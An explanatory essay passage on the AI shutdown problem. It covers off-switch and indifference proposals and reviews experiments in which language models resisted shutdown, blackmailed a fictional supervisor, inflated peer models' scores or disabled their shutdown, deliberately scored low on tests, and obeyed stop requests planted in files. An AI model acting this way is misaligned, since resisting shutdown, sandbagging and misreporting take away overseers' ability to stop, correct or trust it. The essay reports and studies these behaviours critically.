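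Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. Real robots sense only part of their surroundings, training rarely produces an optimal policy, and designers don't choose rewards at random.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later dropped two of these assumptions, optimality and full observation. They found that the key condition is whether a decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting such as its reward can point it at different outcomes. Many imperfect procedures meet this condition, such as one that samples a few plans at random and picks the best. Turner has since become more critical of the original theorems, and on the website TurnTrout calls their focus on optimal policies misleading. Turner also admits there that the 2019 paper treated reward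 as the thing a trained system pursues, when reward is only what training uses to shape the system.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, is the most relevant extension for trained robots. If the patrol robot never experienced a shutdown in training, a goal that ranks "off" high and one that ranks it low fit its training rewards equally well. For any goal that favours shutdown, we can swap the value of "off" with the value of another state that the robot never visited in training but could keep returning to. The swapped goal fits the training data just as well, but under it the robot does better to stay on, provided that it gives later rewards enough weight. This assumes that training gives the robot some goal that fits the data, and that no such goal is much more likely than its swapped version.

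Thorstad argues against counting shuffles by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the robot can enter but never leave. In the warehouse example, if the programmer records ten different off states, one for each colour of a standby light, then ten of the thirteen final states are off states, and shutdown is optimal for about 77 per cent of the shuffles. Only the way the states are recorded has changed. Replying that a sensible robot would value all ten colours alike means abandoning the counting method, which treats every state's value as free to vary.

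This objection rules out using the theorems to estimate how likely a real robot is to resist. Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which is a long way from disempowering humanity. That objection has less force here, because a guard who can't switch off a patrol robot has a problem whether or not the robot could disempower humanity.

Thorstad also argues that a capable agent with reasonable training is no more likely to end up with shuffled values than a decent person is to end up valuing robbery. That may be true of a system that has learned a lot about human morality, but it is less reassuring for a patrol robot that has learned mostly about the corridors it patrols.

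Two other recent papers are similarly cautious about prediction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) drops the assumption that an agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, and still finds that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But it concludes that such results predict behaviour better when agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, and a warehouse robot has no such chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that the theorems hold under their assumptions, but leaves open whether today's leading AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

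### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy was to build robots that aim to satisfy people but are unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues turned this into a simple game between a robot and a human in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot is considering an action whose worth to people is $U$. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty by having chance pick $U$ before the game starts and letting only the human see it.

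Suppose the patrol robot finds a pallet in front of a door and considers dragging it away. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the pallet is blocking a fire exit, in which case moving it is worth +10, and a 20 per cent chance that somebody put it there to keep people off a damaged floor, in which case moving it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. But the guard knows why the pallet is there, and would allow the move in the first case and switch the robot off in the second. Waiting for the guard to decide is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

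The result holds for any beliefs about $U$. A guard who knows $U$ and chooses well turns it into $\max(U, 0)$, which is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. Taking averages gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

where the left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of the better of acting and switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative. The robot gains because the guard's decision carries information. If the switch went off at random 20 per cent of the time, like a lightning strike, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the robot would do better to act.

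A robot has a reason to protect itself if it loses $c$ points when switched off. Waiting is then worth $8 - 0.2c$, because the guard presses the switch in 20 per cent of cases. Once $c$ exceeds 20, waiting is worth less than the 4 points the robot expects from moving the pallet without asking, so it prefers not to ask. With the accidental 50-point penalty for losing power, waiting would be worth −2.

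The shutdown penalty gives the robot a reason to bypass the guard only if the guard doesn't count the same penalty. Suppose a shutdown would do 25 points' worth of harm because the robot is on a ramp and would roll into someone. The guard should then count those 25 points too, and would rather let the robot move the pallet, at −20, than switch it off. The robot has no reason to bypass a guard who would let it proceed anyway. A survival goal creates a conflict because it adds a penalty to the robot's reward that the guard doesn't count. This suggests that the robot's penalty for being shut down should equal the harm the shutdown would do to the people around it.

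### When the guard makes mistakes

Real guards get things wrong. Suppose the guard makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whichever case holds, and set $c$ back to zero. Waiting is then worth

$$0.8(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.2e\times 20 \;=\; 8 - 12e,$$

which beats acting only if $e$ is below one third. Errors also make the robot less tolerant of a survival cost, since the guard now sometimes switches it off for no good reason. At a 10 per cent error rate, the robot starts to bypass the guard when $c$ passes about 10.8 instead of 20.

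Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic guard, who errs more often when less is at stake. The chance that this guard allows the action is $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a worse judge. In the pallet example, waiting is worth about 5.4 if $\beta$ is 10 and about 3.9 if $\beta$ is 20, so the robot stops deferring a little before $\beta$ reaches 20. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

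$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how steeply the guard's approval rises with the action's worth, and $C$ is the event that the guard overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when the guard's judgement is better. A robot that is confident and expects to be overruled often has more to lose by waiting.

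A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But the car has to work out that its passenger is a toddler, and a robot that wrongly judged the guard incompetent would ignore the guard for the same reason.

Learning also reduces the robot's incentive to defer. Suppose that after a month of moving pallets the robot is 99 per cent sure that $U$ is +10. Acting is now worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so it defers only to a guard who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. This does little harm if the robot is right about the pallets, but if it has learned the wrong lesson, it will be hard to stop when someone needs to stop it.

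A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their game also ends after one decision, and the robot can learn about $U$ only from the human's choice. A robot that could learn about $U$ another way might disable the switch, investigate, then decide for itself.

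*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar formal result for robots that learn people's preferences from data. In its model, the human sends the robot a signal about what they want, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate $U$ from it. A robot that faces a fully rational human never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about $U$, and even an uncertain robot may disable it. Many machine-learning models output a single best estimate. In the pallet example that estimate would be 4, which leaves out the possible −20. A robot that took 4 as certain would gain nothing by asking a perfect guard and would lose by asking a fallible one.

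### Making the robot indifferent

Other proposals change what the robot maximizes rather than what it knows. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt AI systems, Perez (2026) finds that engineers have made real progress on resistance to shutdown but have not reached a robust solution.

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Nate Soares, Armstrong and colleagues examined its shortcomings in 2015. The method gives the robot points for being switched off, so that it expects the same total either way. In the checkpoint example, a robot that the guard stops after ten checkpoints would get ten extra points, the number it would have earned by carrying on. It then expects 20 points if it leaves the switch alone and 19 if it spends time jamming it, so it leaves the switch alone. The amount has to be right, because if the robot got 12 extra points instead of ten,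 it would do best to provoke the guard into switching it off.

Even with the right amount of compensation, an indifferent robot has no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch jams by itself and a repair would take as long as one checkpoint, the robot leaves it jammed. If a shortcut through a wet corridor would save time but short-circuit the switch, the robot takes the shortcut. The robot also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown, because compensation makes up for whatever it loses by being stopped. A legged robot would therefore go down the stairs in a way that is fast but impossible to halt safely. Each of these problems needs a separate fix.

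Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard indifference as the best result that this approach can achieve, whereas an uncertain robot has a positive reason to keep its switch. But utility indifference doesn't need the guard to be right. A robot with the correct compensation has no incentive to avoid a shutdown, whether the decision is wise or foolish. This is a considerable advantage for a machine that many different people may have to stop in a hurry.

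### Preferences only between runs of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley treats the shutdown problem as the engineering puzzle of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths.

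Such a patrol robot would prefer a two-hour run with ten checkpoints to a two-hour run with nine. It would have no preference between a two-hour run with ten checkpoints and a four-hour run with 20. Because its preferences are incomplete, it would still have no preference if somebody added an eleventh checkpoint to the two-hour run, whereas an indifferent robot would then choose the two-hour run.

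The gap removes the reason to pay for a longer run. Suppose that jamming the switch costs one checkpoint however long the run turns out to be:

| | If the run lasts two hours | If the run lasts four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 10 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints |
| Jams the switch | 9 checkpoints | 19 checkpoints |

An ordinary reward-maximizing robot jams the switch because doing so guarantees that it runs for four hours. A robot that only has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time leaves the switch alone, because jamming it makes the outcome worse for both possible running times. Unlike utility indifference, this approach doesn't require calculating the right compensation.

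This approach works only when resisting shutdown sets back the robot's other goals. If the robot could block the switch without any such setback, the two rows would be identical and its preferences wouldn't rule out blocking. Some actions that hinder shutdown even improve the results within each column. For example, locking a fire door behind it might save the robot time on its rounds and also keep the guard out, and the robot would lock the door to save time. Like the indifferent robot, it also won't give up a checkpoint to repair a broken switch.

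Such preferences also might not last. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would remove any irrationality that others could exploit. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles forever. Incomplete preferences aren't circular, but they carry a related risk. The robot might swap a two-hour run with ten checkpoints for a four-hour run with 20, and then swap that for a two-hour run with nine. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it ends up worse off. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, so incomplete preferences don't have to make it exploitable. Training is a harder problem, because an ordinary reward gives every run a number and so ranks short runs against long ones, whether or not the designer wants that.

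### The chess computer

Some critics think good engineering would never create the problem these remedies address. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry observes that no chess program resists being switched off, even when it is about to deliver checkmate. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he adds that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades. The machines now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control.

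In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames the word "goal" for the expectation that machines will want to survive. Boudry argues that evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context and come with an impulse to survive, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. On this view, people who expect machines to want to survive are projecting their own evolutionary history onto them.

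A chess program can choose only among legal moves, and its model of the world contains a board but no computer, operator or plug. It couldn't resist being switched off even if resisting would help it win, so ability alone doesn't produce resistance. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) overlooks this limit when it argues directly from a goal of playing good chess to trying to stay on. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects mainly that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers gave it. It also raises the obvious reply that designers could extend the search space.

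Suppose a chess program has a 90 per cent chance of winning if it finishes the game, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its operator will switch it off first, which counts as a loss. Its overall chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. If it can also lock the operator out, at the expense of a weaker position that wins 85 per cent of the time, the same search that finds good chess moves will choose the lock, because 85 per cent is better than 81. This requires no fear of death or evolutionary history. If the designers count an interrupted game as adjourned, to be resumed from the same position, locking the operator out no longer improves the program's chance of winning.

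Boudry is right that resistance to being switched off doesn't come automatically with intelligence, but wrong to infer that it requires either blind evolution or a programmed survival drive. It can come from how the designer scores an interruption and which actions the designer makes available. For example, the actions a patrol robot searches through already include ones involving doors, corridors and the guard.

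Boudry advises making goals conditional and limited in time, so that the robot pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. Scoring the robot only while it is running isn't enough, because a robot that runs for four hours still collects more points than one that runs for two. A very short planning horizon works better. The homeostatic robot that looks only one step ahead would do nothing about a guard who will arrive in ten minutes, but it also couldn't plan an efficient route.

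Boudry also suggests a rule that sets the reward to zero if the robot resists shutdown in any way. Someone would still have to define resistance, which raises the same difficulty as the tampering penalty. The rule could also encourage a robot to resist if it expects to lose points for the rest of the night, since zero would be a better result.

There is little disagreement about survival goals. Boudry would reject Asimov's Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself, and make machines indifferent to shutdown by authorised people. The instrumental argument doesn't contradict this advice, and following it removes one of the two reasons a robot might resist being switched off.

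People disagree more sharply about existing systems, because experiments have recorded language models interfering with their own shutdown. In a reply in the Human Progress newsletter, Boudry interprets this as sophisticated role-play. He argues that the same models comply when the wording or framing changes, and that a stable drive to survive would not depend on them. He may well be right, but a guard still can't switch off a robot that resists because it is playing a role. The explanation matters more to the engineer, because changing the reward can remove an incentive to resist but may not remove a role the model learned from its training text.

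## Experiments on self-preserving behaviour in agents and robots

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes the experiment closest to the guard and the patrol robot. A large language model directed a robot dog on a patrol of a room, using the dog's camera to see and giving it movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the real robot, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown. This happened in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

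The real robot resisted shutdown in three of ten trials. This result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the real robot may resist as often as the simulated one. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

Even a few such trials show that a guard can't rely on a button if the model can act between the press and the shutdown. A switch that cut the power directly would close this gap, although a legged robot might then fall on someone. The trials don't show why the model resisted. It had a patrol to finish, and an unfinished task can be enough reason to resist, as with Russell's coffee robot.

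### More than 100,000 trials without a robot

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran a much larger test on thirteen language models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut down the model's machine. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

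Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over literally any other instruction.

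Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models consistently obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever set the model up, than when it was in a user message. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. The weaker compliance with system prompts is a problem for robot manufacturers, because the system prompt is the natural place for a permanent rule about stopping.

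Thorstad warns against reading too much into the study. It covers a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and Thorstad attributes most of the remaining problem to Grok 4. The lack of harm matters little to a guard who needs a robot to stop. The claim about Grok 4 is also a little too strong, because OpenAI's small o4-mini model still resisted in 23.4 per cent of trials with the instruction in the system prompt, according to a blog post by BlueDot, an AI safety course provider, about a participant's replication of the study.

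### What clearer instructions changed

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a run as compliance only if the model's next action was the command that would shut it down. They ran each condition about 1,000 times.

| Condition | Complied at once |
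|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Also told to allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Told that shutdown outranks everything else, and which command to run | 100% |
| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The top row shows 7 per cent for Gemini, but in the other 93 per cent of runs it often only tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, rather than sabotage the shutdown. When it had been told to allow shutdown but didn't comply at once, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or not losing progress. The wording that achieved full compliance also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in more than 500 runs.

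The researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive does. A BlueDot participant got the same result in a smaller experiment. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's original wording, and in none of 100 runs with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's.

The new wording changed the priority of shutdown and also told the model how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. Part of the improvement therefore came from explaining the procedure. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a patrol robot that a guard stops once a night would resist about once a year.

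Gemini may also have treated the exercise as a puzzle. In 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This rose to 89 per cent when the instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance. These results make a survival motive less likely, but a guard could still be unable to stop a robot that mistook a real emergency for a test.

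When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions, they worked less well than DeepMind's own, though both were sensible ways to give the same order. An owner who has tested one wording many times therefore can't be sure that a robot will obey a guard who sees smoke and shouts whatever comes to mind.

### Telling a survival motive from an unfinished task

A model that resists shutdown halfway through a task could have a survival motive, could be trying to finish the task, or could have conflicting orders with no clear priority among them. All three can produce the same behaviour, so an experimenter has to change the situation until each would lead to different behaviour.

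| Change to the test | Survival motive | Task completion | Unclear orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is done | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| Another machine will finish the task | Resists | Complies | Probably complies |
| The shutdown is permanent | Resists more | Little change | Little change |
| The order ranks shutdown above the task | Resists if the motive is strong enough | Resists if the motive is strong enough | Complies |

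Google DeepMind's results are evidence against a strong survival motive, because its models complied both after finishing the task and when they were about to be wiped. A weak motive could still exist if the models' training to follow instructions outweighs it. The researchers accept this and say the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference.

One reader argued in the comments that unclear instructions don't explain the results. The reader thought the model works out that shutdown would stop it from completing its task, as the instrumental argument predicts, but complies because it gives even more weight to explicit instructions. The reader expected clearer instructions to stop working as models improve, because developers can't list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a specific unfinished task is enough to explain the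 results, and that they give no evidence of a general tendency to stay on. In both accounts, the model has a reason to resist shutdown until somebody gives it an order that covers the case, and the guard's safety depends on that order.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test with no unfinished task. A model gets the same performance figures twice, once as a company's current AI system and once as the proposed replacement, and each time recommends whether the company should keep the current system or replace it. If the replacement makes a fifth fewer errors, for instance, a fair judge should give the same advice in both roles. The benchmark counts how often a model recommends keeping the current system when it has that role, but replacing it when it is the replacement. This is a neat way to isolate bias towards the model's own side, but a model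 that was only playing its part could also switch sides, because the candidate's role is to argue for its own installation, as human job applicants do.

Similar problems affect tests in which a model has a reason to fail an exam on purpose. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya rebuilt a test in which a model reads that if it scores above 50 per cent in arithmetic, its developers will make it unlearn things instead of releasing it. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs, although it can get nearly every question right. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, because the instructions said the purpose was to see whether it could be released. When Gerson and Aditya removed that phrase and marked the passage about consequences as meant for developers only, the rate fell to 6.5 per cent, and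 to 4.2 per cent in another version. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

They conclude that confusion fully explains the low scores. That goes slightly too far, because the changes also made the threat less prominent, so even a model with a survival motive might have reacted less to it. A cleaner test would keep the threat as prominent as before and state plainly that the user wants the highest possible score. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the same problem, that a worrying action alone can't establish a bad motive.

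In the best-known case, recounted by Thorstad, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the scenario made harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal, and that models sometimes justified their actions by their value to the company, not to themselves. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. According to Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that such behaviour almost disappeared when the prompt didn't stress the importance of the original goal.

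Researchers can also look for a motive inside the model, but that work is at an early stage. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried to make a very small model choose "stop" over "keep running" in written scenarios by altering its internal activity. On 96 new shutdown scenarios, each shown with the answers in both orders, this changed only two of the 192 answers. Davaripour also warns that choosing "keep running" doesn't show that the model wants to survive.

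### Newer models and requests they can check

The models in the Palisade and Google DeepMind tests are now old. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The researchers took recordings of AI agents working on software, cut each recording short, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. With 150 tasks, six wordings of the request, ten cutting points and seven models, this made 63,000 tests.

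The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests based on fixing bugs, 3.6 per cent of those based on command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent of those based on real developers' conversations. These rates are much lower than those in the maths test, but they aren't directly comparable, because here a model failed if it postponed the shutdown, refused it or carried on working, and it had no shutdown mechanism to sabotage.

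The models could also check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the tests without any signature or named operator, and in some runs they had planted a false stop request in a file that the model would read while working. The results for the command-line tasks show the difficulty:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a planted request |
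|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests to stop and almost every false one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 96 per cent of genuine requests and about 81 per cent of false ones. A patrol robot that behaved like Fable 5 would sometimes ignore the guard, and one that behaved like Gemini would usually stop for a burglar. When a signature was available, Fable 5 stopped every time. The signature may not be the only reason, because the instructions in those tests also named a trusted operator and gave the model an explicit way to stop.

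Models sometimes disobeyed a request even after confirming that it was genuine. These cases made up 61 per cent of the failures in the tests based on developers' conversations. In some mild cases, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In others, the model put the task first. When a message said that the budget was nearly used up and the model should stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

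The timing of the failures also suggests that the models were trying to finish the task. In the bug-fixing tests, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, when models more often wrote that they had nearly finished. Stopping just before the end wastes the most work, because an unsubmitted fix is worth nothing. A survival motive would not obviously explain this increase. In the command-line tests, however, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6 per cent to 2.9 per cent over the course of the recording, largely because it became less likely to call the request suspicious.

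### Models that protect other models

An unfinished task can't easily explain why a model would protect another model. Computer scientists from Berkeley and Santa Cruz studied this protective behaviour in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 ICML paper. In their scenarios, a model at a fictional company had to assess another model or manage its files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown. It was only given documents showing that it had worked with the other model before.

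All eight models in the study sometimes protected a partner model, for example by inflating its scores or disabling its shutdown. Kahn reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model with which it had a good history. Models also protected partners that had been uncooperative, though less often. A team from Stuttgart and Oxford later found that agents tried to hinder a partner's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026).

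The presence of another model also affected self-protection. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it had a peer and in 1 per cent when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its peer would "lose its partner" if it shut down.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing the task, so they lacked the feature that Google DeepMind blamed for the blackmail results. But the scenarios still give the models a cue, because telling a model about its history with a partner and then putting that partner in danger sets up a familiar story about loyalty. The researchers list role-playing among the possible explanations, and also suggest that safety training may have given the models too broad an idea of harm. Running the same test with a human employee who is about to lose a job, which Song's team hasn't yet done, would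 help, as would running it with a valuable database that is due for deletion. If models protected the database just as often, the explanation would be a general reluctance to destroy things.

Whatever the explanation, an owner with a fleet of patrol robots may not be able to rely on one robot's report on another if an unfavourable report would lead to a shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 typically refused to do the job and said why, which is easier to deal with than a false report because the owner would know to ask someone else.

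### Agents that can starve, fight and reproduce

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Each agent was a language model that received a description of its surroundings and chose an action. Most of the agents had no assigned task. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and finding food added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, kill others to take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce.

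When food was plentiful, the agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of an intrinsic drive, but the evidence is weak. The experiment used only GPT-4o-mini because running a growing population became too expensive. The prompt also told agents that they could reproduce. The sample prompt in the paper lists reproduction as one of just six main actions, so an agent choosing at random would reproduce about one time in six whenever it had enough energy. The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but they did not compare reproduction with random choice.

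In another experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but it was almost certainly six for each model and condition. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations also fit. One condition averages 0.333 acts of sharing with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what six trials give if one contains two acts and the others none. So GPT-4o attacked in five trials out of six.

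Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's attacks to one in six trials. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. With so few trials, however, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials with or without the sentence. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are reported inconsistently, as its attacks disappeared under the original prompt according to the text but under the game prompt according to the table. If the effect on GPT-4o is real, Boudry's view that models respond to the role they are given explains it at least as well as a survival instinct does.

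The experiment most relevant to robots did give agents a task, which was to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In some trials the path was safe. In others it crossed poison, and the prompt included a warning that the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every trial with the safe path, but each complied in only 33 per cent of trials with poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions. Six trials per condition are weak evidence about any one model, but across all eight models compliance fell from 45 trials out of 48 to 31 out of 48, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

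It isn't clear that the obedient models did better. On the safe path, agents that complied usually advanced 14 squares. In the poison version, the three fully obedient models averaged 6.7 squares, which suggests that they died before reaching the treasure. If so, the order was impossible to carry out, and an owner would rather have the robot that stayed out. A patrol robot that refuses to enter a flooded corridor is avoiding danger in the ordinary sense, and a homeostatic controller would do the same. The owner would care whether the robot reports the refusal, and whether the guard can overrule it when someone is trapped at the far end.

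### A delivery robot with a low battery

Unlike agents in a grid world, a robot can really run out of power. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office and asked them to deliver butter. Each model tried each task five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people steering the same robot remotely completed 95 per cent.

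During development, the charging dock broke down while the robot's battery was running out. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model controlling the robot, produced pages of increasingly wild text, including a mock therapy session and a musical about docking. The researchers couldn't reproduce this in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge. Sonnet 3.5's text reads like a comedy sketch about a robot in distress, and there is no sign that it helped the robot recharge.

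The incident prompted Sharrock and colleagues to run a deliberate test. They made models believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, and offered to fix the charger in return for confidential information on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, possibly without recognising that it was confidential. GPT-5 declined to send a picture but revealed where the laptop was. The paper reports no comparison with a fully charged robot, so it is unclear whether the low battery made any difference. If the models would have disclosed the same information with a full battery, the test shows a security problem rather than self-preservation.

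The robot also drove down stairs. At first, the model didn't know that it was controlling a wheeled robot, and it began to avoid stairs once the researchers told it. Even then, it often mistook stairs for ramps or other surfaces. On one occasion, it moved closer to photograph some stairs so that it could warn people about them, and drove off the edge. A lack of self-preservation didn't cause any of these incidents.

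Models have since become better at controlling robots. In tests that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, the best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot. One task tested whether the model knew how wide its robot was, and none involved a failing battery. Models still did badly at keeping track of where they were, and that kind of mistake can make a robot fall down a staircase. A cliff sensor that can overrule the language model would prevent the fall whether or not the model recognises the stairs.

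## How a machine can build another machine like itself

If a patrol robot ignores the guard, its owner can still lock it in and cut the power to its charger. That would not be enough if the robot had already built others elsewhere. Many people used to think that no machine could build another machine like itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, lists the usual objections. Some critics held that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line produces cars but no number of cars could produce an assembly line. Others argued that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, but the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

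Suppose a machine contains a description of itself, and describing the rest of the machine takes $m$ symbols. If the description also had to include a full copy of itself, its length $d$ would have to be at least $m + d$, which is impossible for any finite description. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way to avoid this problem in the late 1940s.

### Von Neumann's scheme

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the parts of a machine that can build another like itself. A constructor, $A$, follows a description of any machine and builds that machine from parts around it. A copier, $B$, duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller, $C$, runs the other two in order. The machine also carries a tape, $\phi(A+B+C)$, which describes all three.

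When the machine reproduces, its controller has the copier make two copies of the tape. The constructor follows one copy, using it up, and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The original controller then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The new machine has everything its parent had, so it can reproduce too.

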